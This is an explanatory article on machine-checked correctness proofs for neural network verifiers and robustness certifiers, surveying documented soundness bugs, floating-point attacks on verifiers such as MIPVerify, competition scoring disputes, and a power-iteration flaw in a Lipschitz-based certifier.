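# Machine-checked proofs for the tools that verify and certify machine-learning systems

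## What it means to prove a checking tool correct

Neural networks now do work in which mistakes can be harmful, such as recognising objects on a road or telling malware from harmless files, and engineers have built tools to check them. A neural network *verifier* is a program that takes a network and a property and determines whether the property holds for every input in a given region. A *certifier* uses a numerical check to decide whether one particular output of a network would stay the same under small changes to the input. Like other programs, both can have bugs, and a bug can make them report that an unsafe network is safe. One remedy is to state mathematically what the tool must do, then have a computer check a proof that the tool's code does it for every possible input.

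### Classifiers and robustness

A classifier network turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into one score for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. In the plain design that Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, work with, the network is a sequence of matrices M₁, …, Mₙ, one per layer. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by its matrix. After every layer except the last, the network also applies a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces each negative number in the vector with 0 and leaves the rest alone. With R for ReLU, the whole computation on an input v₁ is

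N(v₁) = Mₙvₙ, where vᵢ₊₁ = R(Mᵢvᵢ) for 1 ≤ i < n.

The prediction is ArgMax(N(v₁)), the position of the largest score. Most networks in use also add a constant vector at each layer, and many have other kinds of layer, but the definitions below carry over to them.

Such networks can change their prediction when somebody alters the input by an amount too small to notice. Robustness is the absence of this fault around a given input. For an input v and a perturbation bound ε (the largest distance by which the input may change), the output N(v) is robust if

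for all u: ‖v − u‖ ≤ ε ⟹ ArgMax(N(v)) = ArgMax(N(u)).

Here ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length of a vector. Some papers, such as *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024), instead limit the change to each pixel. The formula does not require the prediction to be right, so a network that classifies a cat as a dog can still be robust. The formula also treats the network as a function on real numbers, but a deployed network computes with rounded numbers, so *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) distinguishes the theoretical network from the deployed one.

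A small example illustrates the definition. A network has two input numbers, x and y. Its first matrix computes x − y and y − x, and its second matrix leaves both values unchanged. On the input (3, 1), the first layer gives (2, −2), ReLU turns this into (2, 0), and the prediction is class 1. At (1.95, 2.05), which is just under 1.5 away, the output is (0, 0.1) and the prediction is class 2, so the original output is not robust at ε = 1.5. It is robust at ε = 1, because the prediction changes only where y exceeds x, and all such points are more than 1.41 away. This example is small enough to work out on paper, but an image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, and the region around it contains far more inputs than anyone could test.

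### What verifiers and certifiers answer

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the verifier's general task as deciding whether the output N(x) of a network N satisfies a condition Ψ for every input x that satisfies a condition Φ. For robustness, Φ is the condition that x lies within ε of the original input, and Ψ is the condition that the predicted class stays the same. A verifier can give three answers, which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes as 1 (proved), −1 (found a counterexample, an input that breaks the property) and 0 (inconclusive).

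Many verifiers reach the answer "proved" by computing a region that is guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce from the permitted inputs. If the whole region satisfies Ψ, so does the network. If part of the region violates Ψ, the network may still satisfy it, since the region is usually larger than necessary, and the verifier can split the inputs into smaller pieces and try again. A certifier avoids this search by comparing the top score's lead over the others with a precomputed limit on how much of that lead a change of size ε could remove. This comparison takes little enough computation to run on each output as the network produces it.

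People want these answers because tests cannot supply them. *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023), a joint report by the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) and the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace, examined formal methods for assessing the robustness of machine-learning models and found that the tools still had to scale better. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, call formal guarantees essential for certification in safety-critical applications. An answer in a certification file carries more weight than a test result, so an error in it matters more.

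A verifier or certifier is *sound* if it never answers that a property holds when it does not. It is *complete* if it always answers that a property holds when it does. Either quality is trivial to get without the other, since a program that always outputs "unknown" is sound and one that always outputs "holds" is complete. Getting both takes a lot of computation. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that complete verifiers take time that grows exponentially, while incomplete ones lose precision and fail to prove deep networks robust. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an entry that describes the verifier PyRAT as complete for ReLU networks "given enough time". Under a time limit, even a complete verifier will often return no answer.

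An unsound tool does more harm than one that fails to prove a true property. When a tool fails to prove a true property, its users have no guarantee, and they know it. An unsound tool gives them a false guarantee, and they may drop a safeguard or skip further tests because of it, which makes it worse than having no tool. The competition's scoring reflects this difference by giving 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for "unknown" or a timeout, and −150 for an incorrect answer.

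A false "holds" is also hard to notice because it comes with no input to test, whereas anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Ladner and colleagues concede that the true answer to a competition problem is generally unknown in advance. Zhou and colleagues point out that when one verifier reports that a property holds and no other tool can find a counterexample, comparing the tools does not settle whether the verifier is right. Well-known verifiers have reported that properties held when they did not.

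### Specifications, invariants and proofs

To prove a tool correct, its developers first need a *specification*, a formal statement of what the program must do. It usually consists of a *precondition*, which must be true when the program starts, and a *postcondition*, which must be true when it finishes. Logicians write {P} s {Q} for the claim that if P holds at the start of program s, then Q holds at its end. For a certifier, the natural postcondition is "if the answer is 'certified', the output is robust at ε". This covers only soundness. A certifier that refuses every output also satisfies it, so the developers have to show by experiment that the tool is useful.

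A loop may run any number of times, so a proof cannot follow each case separately. Instead, the proof uses a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop begins and that every pass preserves. By induction, the invariant is true whenever the loop stops, and at that point it must imply the postcondition.

A *machine-checked proof* is a proof written in a formal language, with every step checked by a program. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) stress in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* that nobody has to understand why such a proof is correct to rely on it.

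### A small example: the maximum of a list

Here is a routine that should return the largest number in a list, with its precondition after "requires" and its postconditions after "ensures".

```
method Maximum(s: list of integers) returns (m: integer)
  requires  s is not empty
  ensures   every element of s is at most m
  ensures   m is an element of s
{
  m := 0;  i := 0;
  while i < length(s) {
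    if s[i] > m { m := s[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The routine returns 9 on the list 4, 9, 2. A tester who expects lists of prices or ages can run a million examples with positive numbers, and the routine will pass every time.

The first postcondition can be proved with the invariant "each of the first i elements is at most m". This holds before the loop, when i is 0 and there are no elements to check, and each pass preserves it. When the loop stops, i equals the length of the list, so the invariant covers every element. The second postcondition needs an invariant about where m comes from, and the one that holds for this code is "m is either 0 or one of the first i elements". When the loop stops, that leaves open the case in which m is 0 and the list contains no 0. For the list −3, −1, −7, the routine does return 0, so the second postcondition is false and cannot be proved. Attempting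 the proof leads to this error even if the person writing it had not thought of negative numbers beforehand.

Starting with m := s[0] and i := 1 fixes this. The invariant becomes "m is one of the first i elements", and the proof succeeds. The proof now also needs the precondition, because an empty list has no element s[0]. Without the "requires" line, the proof fails again because the list could be empty.

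The proof covers all lists, not just the inputs somebody chose to test, so it can rule out bugs that nobody anticipated. However, it rules out only bugs that violate the specification. If the second "ensures" line is deleted from the faulty routine, the proof succeeds with the bug still in place, since 0 is at least as large as −3, −1 and −7. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of programs with proofs, gives a similar case for sorting. If the specification doesn't require the output to be a rearrangement of the input, a program can return any sorted list and still satisfy it. The paper also cites the company Harmonic, which found specification errors in 10% of Verina, another such benchmark, even though its makers had validated the specifications with tests.

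### Program verifiers and proof assistants

Two families of software check such proofs. The first is the *program verifier*, which takes code with specifications and invariants and does most of the proving itself. The best known in this field is Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. As *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025) explains, Dafny works backwards from the postcondition to the weakest precondition, the exact condition under which the program will end with the postcondition satisfied. It passes the resulting logical formula to a solver, typically Z3, which looks for a way to make the formula false. If none exists, the program is correct with respect to its specification.

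Z3 sometimes fails to find a proof that exists, and the developer then has to guide it with extra assertions and lemmas, as *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* (2024) describes. A failed check in Dafny can therefore mean that the code has a bug or only that an assertion or lemma is missing.

In a *proof assistant*, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, a person directs the proof. Selsam and colleagues say it consists of a programming language, a language for stating theorems and tools for constructing proofs. The user issues commands called tactics, and the assistant shows what remains to be proved. In their demonstration, a program should compute the derivative of log(1 + eˣ), but its code returns 1/(1 + eˣ). After a few tactics, the remaining goal in Lean is 1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ). This is false for every x except 0, and its right-hand side is the formula the program should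 have used. Once the proof is complete, a small separate program can check it.

A program verifier saves its user work but requires them to trust more software. Zhao and colleagues had language models write and prove 77 textbook algorithms under matching specifications. Gemini-3 Flash managed 40.3% of them in Dafny and 7.8% in Lean, which suggests how much of the work Dafny's solver does, at least for a language model. But a proof in Dafny depends on Z3, a very large program with a history of bugs, whereas a proof in Lean depends on a small kernel. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) adds that Dafny's compiler and its generator of logical conditions are substantial programs too. The two families of tools overlap. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), Isabelle also has powerful automation, and the language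 F\* combines a solver with tactics.

### The method, the code and the single answer

When somebody describes a verifier as proved correct, it is worth asking what exactly the proof is about.

A correctness proof may be about the mathematics of the method. Many certification techniques come with a theorem on paper that any output they certify is robust, and a proof assistant can check such a theorem. This doesn't show that the programmers implemented the method faithfully. Zhou and colleagues point out that a verifier with a sound design can still be unsound in practice because its implementation contains bugs.

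A proof about the tool's code closes that gap, since it covers every loop and comparison in the program. *Who Verifies the Verifiers?* (2020) gives such a proof for a SAT solver, a program that decides whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Its Dafny proof shows that the solver is sound and complete and always terminates. The verified solver runs at roughly half the speed of an equivalent solver in C++. The main obstacle is effort. Tobler and colleagues estimate that verifying an implementation takes about ten times as much work as programming it. Modern network verifiers are also large. For example, α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, runs on graphics processors through the libraries PyTorch and CUDA, and it calls a commercial optimiser for some problems. A proof of its code would have to cover all of this or assume that it works correctly.

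The remaining option is to prove each answer separately. Some verifiers output a *proof certificate* along with the answer "holds", and a much smaller program, the *proof checker*, checks it. Only the checker's code needs to be proved correct, so the verifier can be as complicated as its developers like. If a bug leads the verifier to a false answer, a sound checker will reject the certificate, and the user gets no answer instead of a false one. However, developers have to build certificates into the verifier, and the checker has to run on every answer. Zhou and colleagues also object that the existing technique works only for a specific verifier.

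### The trusted base

Whichever of these a proof is about, it carries over to the running tool only if certain other things are right. Together they form the *trusted base*:

- the specification, including its mathematical model of the network;
- the axioms, which are the statements that the proof assumes without proof;
- the software that accepted the proof, with any solver it uses;
- the compiler and the runtime system;
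- any unverified code that the tool calls, or that reads its input and prints its answer;
- the agreement between the arithmetic in the specification and the floating-point (finite-precision) arithmetic of the deployed network;
- the operating system and the hardware.

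## Errors found in neural network verifiers

Widely used neural network verifiers have given false answers, both in competitions and in experiments designed to trigger errors. The known errors are of three kinds. A *coding mistake* makes the program depart from its own method. A *rounding error in the tool* occurs when the program follows its method, but finite-precision arithmetic gives a comparison the wrong result. With a *wrong assumption about the network*, the answer is right for the network the verifier analysed, but the network people run computes something slightly different. A correctness proof that treats all numbers as exact would rule out coding mistakes but not the other two kinds.

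### Coding mistakes

At the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported that every property in a benchmark of vision transformers (a type of image network) held, and no other entrant found a counterexample. According to Zhou and colleagues, the result later proved unsound because of problems with an external solver. The benchmark was a poor test of soundness because, as Kaulen and colleagues note, its makers had filtered out most of the instances that had counterexamples.

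Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench so that testers would know the right answer in advance. For each network, they drew 20 random inputs, randomly assigned each to one of two classes, and kept the regions of permitted changes around the inputs from overlapping. For ten of the inputs, they also chose a point near the edge of the region as a counterexample. They then trained the network to misclassify these ten points and classify everything else in the regions correctly.

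These two aims conflict, and the training needed two techniques to reconcile them. First, ordinary training would push the wrong class's score far above the right one's at the planted points, making the counterexamples easy to find, so Zhou and colleagues stopped rewarding the network once the wrong class led by 0.01. Second, in every round of training, an attack program searched the rest of each region for misclassified inputs, and the network learned to classify them correctly. Training on only the latest of these inputs tended to undo earlier corrections, so the training reused inputs found in the last 300 rounds. In trials on one architecture, networks trained on only the latest inputs contained no hidden counterexamples.

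After training, the researchers attacked each network much harder, with up to 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded a planted counterexample if the attack found any counterexample in its region. Of the 260 they had planted across 26 networks, 206 remained. The benchmark also has 260 regular instances with no planted counterexample, so developers cannot assume that every property is false. The networks are small, taking 10 to 75 numbers as input, because verifiers often time out on larger ones and a timeout reveals no bug.

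Any answer of "holds" on one of the 206 instances is false. Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers, with two search strategies for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and two yearly versions of Marabou. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false answers. The others did, on three types of network:

| Verifier | Type of network | False "holds" | Cause | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | average pooling | 10 or 7 of 20, depending on strategy | wrong assumption in a shared library | yes |
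| NeuralSAT | average pooling | 10 or 4 of 20, depending on strategy | the same | yes |
| Marabou 2023 | tanh | 10 of 18 | unknown | no false answers from the 2024 version |
| Marabou 2023 | vision transformer | 19 of 20 | unknown | 2024 version does not support these networks |

An average-pooling layer slides a window over an image and outputs the average of the pixels inside it. The window's width is the kernel size, and the number of pixels it moves each time is the stride. Both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT compute their bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, whose code treated the two numbers as equal. When they differed, the library computed wrong bounds without warning. Its developers used the test cases to fix the bug, and both verifiers adopted the fix. The two verifiers came from different universities but had agreed on false answers because they shared a library, so agreement between tools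 is weaker evidence than it seems.

The Marabou errors are harder to classify because nobody has established their specific cause. Marabou's developers suspect the way it interacts with the quadratic programming engine of Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. The cause could be a coding mistake in either program. Coding mistakes also occur in certifiers, including the one by Leino and colleagues discussed in the next section.

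### Rounding in the tool

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that exploits rounding errors in computer arithmetic. Double-precision numbers have 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones, so if ω is above 2⁵³, the sum ω + 1 may round back to ω. Then (ω + 1) − ω gives 0 but (ω − ω) + 1 gives 1, although the two are equal in ordinary arithmetic.

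They targeted MIPVerify, a complete verifier. It encodes the network and the permitted inputs as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. An external solver then checks whether any permitted input receives the wrong label. The solver's own rules, which are often proprietary, set the order of its additions.

The simplest version of the attack is a network with one input x between 0 and 1. Writing R for ReLU, three of its neurons compute

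A = R(x − 0.5), B = R(σA + 1), C = R(ωB − ω + 1),

where σ is below −2 and ω is huge. If x is at most 0.5, then A is 0, B is 1 and C is ω − ω + 1, which is 1. As x rises above 0.5, B drops below 1 and C almost immediately becomes 0. The final classification depends on C, so the network has two classes. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets C right. If the solver adds it earlier, C is 0 for every x, and one of the classes seems never to occur.

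Zombori and colleagues tested MIPVerify on 500 values of σ and 17 values of ω with three solvers, Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK. In every case it falsely reported that no input in the range could change the prediction. Because a weight as large as 10¹⁷ is easy to spot, they also built networks in which ω is the product of ordinary weights across a chain of layers. With 50 layers and ω = 2⁵⁴, these weights average only about 2.1. On these networks, MIPVerify gave the same false answer in every case with ω above 2⁵⁴ and in more than 92% of cases with ω exactly 2⁵⁴.

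They then used the neuron C as the switch for a backdoor in a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network moves its prediction up by one, so that a 3 becomes a 4. That pixel is 0 in every MNIST image, so the network's test accuracy stays at 98.11%. An attacker can trigger the backdoor with a change well within the permitted bound of 0.1, so the network is not robust on any image. MIPVerify nevertheless reported counterexamples or errors for only 4.38% of the test images, the same as for the original network. An authority that relied on this result would approve a network whose maker could change its predictions at will.

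A simple defence against this particular attack is to change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. This leaves the accuracy unchanged, but the two huge weights no longer cancel. About half the time, this permanently disables the backdoor. Otherwise the verifier can detect it, and in a test of one such network MIPVerify exposed the backdoor on 98.3% of the images. Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to survive this defence.

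Rounding can also affect tools that output a distance instead of a yes or no. Some methods compute a *certified radius*, a distance within which no change to the input can alter the prediction. If the true distance to the nearest change of class is 2/3 and a tool rounds to three decimal digits, it outputs 0.667, and a change of size 0.6669 can alter the prediction despite being within the certified radius. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes a systematic search for such changes. The search found them for linear classifiers, for which the radius can in theory be exact, and for a neural network for which a prominent verifier had computed a conservative radius.

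Measuring the change also involves rounding, so the paper distinguishes two attackers. The weaker one needs only a change whose length, as computed by common software, is below the radius. The stronger one must find a change whose true length is below the radius. The stronger attacker had lower success rates, but they were still above zero, whereas a correct certificate would allow no successes. As a defence, the paper proposes *rounded interval arithmetic*, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and rounds these outwards so that the true value stays between them.

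### Wrong assumptions about the network

Even a verifier that calculated exactly could give a false answer about a deployed network, because the network rounds its own results. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, demonstrated this with MIPVerify and five ways of computing a convolutional layer in PyTorch, two on CPUs and three on GPUs. The five are mathematically equivalent but perform the operations differently, so their rounding errors differ. Changing one pixel by as little as a millionth made the outputs fluctuate irregularly.

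The attack looks for an image that is only just robust. For an image x, let L(x) be the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class, so that the prediction changes once L(x) falls below 0. An image x₀ is robust if the smallest value of L over all permitted changes is positive. This minimum varies continuously with x₀. It is positive for a robust image and negative for one that the network assigns to another class, so somewhere between the two it is positive but smaller than any rounding error. Jia and Rinard find such a case in three steps:

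1. They darken a robust image by multiplying all its pixels by a factor α, and search for a value of α at which MIPVerify answers "robust" although it answers "not robust" at a value less than 10⁻⁷ lower. The darkened image is x₀.
2. They ask MIPVerify whether L stays above various small thresholds. When the answer is no, the verifier has to supply a counterexample, and this gives them a permitted image x₁ at which L is close to its minimum.
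3. They add random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to patches of x₁, keeping those that lower L as the deployed network computes it, until L falls below 0 or the attempts run out.

The search succeeds when it finds an image that lies within a region MIPVerify reported as safe but that the deployed network misclassifies. Jia and Rinard ran the search on 32 images from each of two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), with all five implementations. It succeeded in 82 of these 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. It succeeded at least once against every implementation on each dataset, and most often against Winograd, a fast algorithm, with 32 successes in 64 cases. In 18 cases the deployed network already misclassified x₁, so the third step was not needed. Rounding inside the solver may also have contributed to some of the successes, because the experiment did not separate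 it from rounding in the network.

These images lie at the limit of what is robust. The results show what an attacker who can choose the input can do. They do not mean that a quarter of MIPVerify's answers are false, because ordinary photographs are usually further from that limit. Jia and Rinard argue that leaving a small safety margin, for example by verifying a network for changes of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, is not enough. Nothing guarantees that the error is smaller than the margin, and an attacker who supplies the network can scale its scores to make the error larger.

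Incomplete verifiers are partly protected against rounding errors because they overestimate the range of outputs a network can produce. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, verified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. To get a false answer from it, Jia and Rinard had to design the network as well. Their network has two output scores, u and the constant 10⁻⁷. They chose the bias of the neuron that computes u so that, in exact arithmetic, u is 0 for every permitted input, but a slightly larger bias would make it positive for some. All the earlier ReLUs are always active, so CROWN can merge their layers into a single linear calculation. It proves that u is always 0 and therefore that the second class always wins. The deployed network computes the layers one at a time, with different rounding errors, and for some inputs these errors push u above 10⁻⁷. Jia and Rinard found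 such inputs for all five implementations.

This is hard to correct because a verifier would have to account for rounding in the particular implementation that will be deployed. Its answer might no longer hold after a switch to Winograd or to less precise hardware. Jia and Rinard therefore ask verifier developers to state which implementations the answers apply to. They also suggest changing the network so that every activation is a multiple of some number s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁. The exact results are then multiples of s₀s₁, and if s₀s₁ is more than twice the largest possible error, rounding each result to the nearest multiple removes the error entirely. The deployed program must still be the one assumed during verification, and an attacker who controls the deployment environment can break that assumption, as a later section shows.

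### Disagreements in the verification competition

Verifiers contradict one another in public most often at the verification competition, VNN-COMP. When tools disagree, any tool that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organisers check it by running the network on it with a standard program, onnxruntime. If the counterexample is valid, every tool that answered "holds" receives the penalty for an incorrect answer. In 2025 some tools supplied counterexamples with no outputs, or with outputs that did not match those of onnxruntime, so the organisers ignored the supplied outputs and recomputed them from the inputs.

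That year they ran into a new problem. Kaulen and colleagues report that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another because of rounding. They scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that came within 10⁻⁶ of a violation. The numbers of wrong results in the main track, which include reported violations without a valid counterexample, were very different:

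| Tool | Wrong results, no tolerance | Wrong results, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

SobolBox samples inputs instead of proving anything, and its developer describes its "holds" answers as "high-confidence but unsound", so the other changes are more informative. On a benchmark of 200 CIFAR-100 instances, NNV answered "holds" 190 times and took first place under the strict rule. α,β-CROWN received credit for 29 violations on the same instances, so the two tools must have earned points for contradictory answers on at least 19 of them. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's answers were counted as wrong and it fell to last place. NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors.

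The competition also included a version of SoundnessBench with 50 instances, all of which had counterexamples. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, found all 50. NeuralSAT answered "holds" on 12 and CORA on 18, and both received points for these answers under the strict rule. Under the second scoring, which applied the tolerance, NeuralSAT's total of wrong results rose by 12 and CORA's by 18, almost certainly because of these answers.

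The strict rule can reward a false "holds" when a genuine counterexample fails to reproduce on the organisers' machine, while the tolerant rule can penalise a correct "holds" because of an input that comes close to violating the property but doesn't. For future competitions, Kaulen and colleagues propose scoring against the known answer where there is one and, in the longer term, requiring tools to prove every "holds" answer.

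### Why tests cannot show that no errors remain

Benchmarks with known answers find errors. Besides SoundnessBench, the 2025 competition included 100 networks that encode logical formulas, half of which have a solution. SobolBox gave 33 wrong results on these networks. Fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs, could extend such tests to many more networks. However, each test covers only one network and one property. For example, the average-pooling bug appears only when the stride differs from the kernel size, so tests in which the two are equal cannot reveal it.

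A verifier can also pass a soundness test because it gives no answer. On the tanh networks and vision transformers in SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN never returned "holds", even for the regular instances, so the absence of errors is not evidence that its bounds for those networks are correct.

Zhou and colleagues measured how large an error has to be before their benchmark detects it. They altered α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT so that each time the verifiers split a problem, they discarded a random share of the subproblems without proving them, which makes any "holds" answer unreliable. On the four networks tested, the first false answer appeared only when the share reached between 38% and 45%, so a verifier that discarded a third of its subproblems at each split would have passed. In a second experiment, they made the computed bounds too narrow, and the error had to reach between 26% and 50% before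 the benchmark detected it.

Rounding errors are even harder to find by testing, because they matter only for rare combinations of numbers. Jia and Rinard had to query the verifier repeatedly to find theirs, and their search still failed in 238 of 320 cases. No amount of testing on ordinary MNIST images would reveal the backdoor of Zombori and colleagues, because none of those images has a bright top left pixel.

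## Four faults in an unverified robustness certifier

A certifier is much simpler than a network verifier, but it can go wrong in similar ways. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) presents a certifier that adds almost nothing to a network's running time, and gives a pen-and-paper proof that the outputs it certifies are robust. Tobler and colleagues nevertheless found three ways to get false certificates from the published program, and a flaw in the algorithm it depends on.

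### The margin check

The design rests on a *Lipschitz constant*, an upper limit on how fast a function's output can change relative to its input. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, a change of size ε in the input changes the output by at most εL. The function that matters here is the *margin*, the score of the predicted class minus the score of another class. Writing N(v)[j] for the score of class j on input v, a number Lᵢⱼ is a margin Lipschitz constant for classes i and j if, for all inputs v and u,

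|(N(v)[j] − N(v)[i]) − (N(u)[j] − N(u)[i])| ≤ Lᵢⱼ ‖v − u‖.

Suppose the network predicts class j on v. Class i can overtake it only if the margin between them disappears, and a change of size ε can remove at most εLᵢⱼ of that margin. The output is therefore robust if

N(v)[j] − N(v)[i] > εLᵢⱼ for every class i other than j.

The constants do not depend on the input, so the program can compute them once after training, and each check then takes little computation. Leino and colleagues certified the outputs for the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds, while two earlier methods took 5.8 seconds and 42 minutes.

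They built the check into the network as an extra class, written ⊥, whose score is the largest value of N(v)[i] + εLᵢⱼ over all classes i other than j. If ⊥ has the highest score, the network gives no prediction. Otherwise, its prediction comes with a robustness certificate.

The extra class also helps with training. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain that networks built from most standard layers have a Lipschitz constant, but the usual estimates of it are so large that the resulting certificates cover only tiny changes. ⊥ is never the right answer in the training data of Leino and colleagues, so training penalises the network whenever it fails to certify an example, which pushes the constants down. For CIFAR-10, the computed bound was above ten million after ordinary training and 15.8 after theirs.

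They measured success by *verified robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the certifier certifies as robust. On MNIST at ε = 1.58, they reached 62.8%, compared with 47.9% for the best earlier deterministic method.

### Deriving the constants

The constants come from the network's matrices. The *operator norm* of a matrix M, written ‖M‖ₒₚ and also known as the spectral norm, is the largest factor by which M can lengthen a vector. So ‖Mv‖ ≤ ‖M‖ₒₚ‖v‖ for every v, and putting v − u in place of v gives

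‖Mv − Mu‖ ≤ ‖M‖ₒₚ ‖v − u‖.

Applying M to two vectors therefore multiplies the distance between them by at most ‖M‖ₒₚ. ReLU cannot increase the distance, since |R(x) − R(y)| ≤ |x − y| for any two numbers. So ‖M‖ₒₚ is a Lipschitz constant for a whole layer, and the product of the layers' norms is a Lipschitz constant for the layers applied in sequence.

In the last layer, the margin between classes j and i is the dot product of the incoming vector with the difference between rows j and i of the matrix. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the length of the row difference limits how fast the margin can change. Together these steps give

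Lᵢⱼ = ‖M₁‖ₒₚ × … × ‖Mₙ₋₁‖ₒₚ × ‖Mₙ[j] − Mₙ[i]‖.

The two-input network from the first section shows how conservative this formula can be. Its first matrix, which computes x − y and y − x, has operator norm 2. The row difference in its second matrix is (1, −1), with length 1.41, so L is 2.83. On the input (3, 1), the margin is 2. The certifier can therefore certify the output for ε up to about 0.7, although the output is robust up to 1.41. The formula's value for L is twice as high as it should be because it ignores the fact that ReLU sets one of the two numbers to 0.

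Three of the four faults make L too small, which can cause the certifier to issue false certificates. Overestimating L makes it withhold some valid certificates but never causes a false one.

### Power iteration approaches the norm from below

Exact methods for computing the operator norm of a matrix M are slow when M is large, so Leino and colleagues use *power iteration*. It starts with a random vector v₁ and repeatedly computes vᵢ₊₁ = MᵀMvᵢ, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. Each step turns the vector further towards the direction that M lengthens most. The estimate of the norm is ‖Mvᵢ‖/‖vᵢ‖, the factor by which M lengthens the current vector.

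For example, the matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere has norm 3. The start vector (1, 1) gives a first estimate of √10/√2, or about 2.24. The next vector, (9, 1), gives 2.98, and the one after that, (81, 1), gives 2.9998. No estimate can exceed 3, because each is the factor by which the matrix lengthens one vector, and the norm is the largest such factor.

The theorem of Leino and colleagues assumes that L is an upper limit, so a certifier needs a number that is certain to be at least as large as each norm that goes into L. Power iteration supplies a lower limit instead. The fault is therefore in the method rather than the code, and even a program that followed the method perfectly, with exact arithmetic, could issue a false certificate.

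*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) had already pointed out that power iteration gives an underestimate, but said a few steps are often accurate enough. Leino and colleagues write that the method "must be run to convergence" before the network is used. In the example above, the third estimate is within a hundredth of a percent of the true value, but convergence is much slower when a matrix stretches vectors in many directions by almost the same amount.

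*How Many Power Iteration Steps do 1-Lipschitz Networks Need?* (2025) works out such a case, a diagonal matrix with one entry of 1 and the rest slightly smaller. For a network with 27 layers and vectors of about 65,000 numbers, getting within 10% of the overall constant can take at least 1,000 steps per layer, and within 1% can take 10,000. By comparison, *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) treats 100 steps as usually sufficient.

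Stopping the calculation once it settles does not solve this. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021) stops it when the vector, rescaled to length 1, changes by no more than 0.001 in a step. Suppose a diagonal matrix has 65,536 rows, with one diagonal entry of 1 and the rest 0.9, and the start vector has equal components. The vector moves by only about 0.0009 in the first step, so the calculation stops with an estimate of 0.9, which is 10% too low.

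Power iteration can also get stuck during training. To save time, Leino and colleagues keep each layer's vector from one training step to the next instead of restarting. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018), an earlier paper on certification, reports that in some layers the vector settles on a single component and stays there however much the weights change. For example, if the vector has settled on (1, 0) and training changes the entries of a diagonal weight matrix from 3 and 1 to 3 and 5, the estimate remains 3 although the norm is now 5. To address this, the paper's method adds a small disturbance to the vector at every step.

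Someone who supplies a network could exploit the flaw by choosing matrices on which power iteration converges slowly. The flaw might also arise without an attacker, because training rewards low estimates. *How Many Power Iteration Steps do 1-Lipschitz Networks Need?* suggests that training may therefore produce matrices whose norms power iteration underestimates. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the flaw, because the estimates are accurate for most matrices and a stalled estimate looks like a converged one.

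It is unclear how often the flaw leads to false certificates in practice, and Tobler and colleagues do not demonstrate an attack that uses it alone. The product of the norms usually exceeds the network's true constant, which leaves some room for error. If the start vector is random, a tool can also allow for the error by calculating a bound on it that holds with high probability after a given number of steps. But the flaw affects more than one tool, since *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes power iteration as the standard way to estimate a linear layer's constant. Tobler and colleagues replaced power iteration in their own certifier with Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above.

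### A safeguard against division by zero

Repeated multiplication by MᵀM can make the vector too large for the computer to represent, so the program divides the vector by its length after each step. Division would fail for a vector of length 0, so the program first adds 10⁻⁹ to the length. This shrinks the result by about one part in a billion for a vector of length 1, but by half or more for a vector of length 10⁻⁹ or less.

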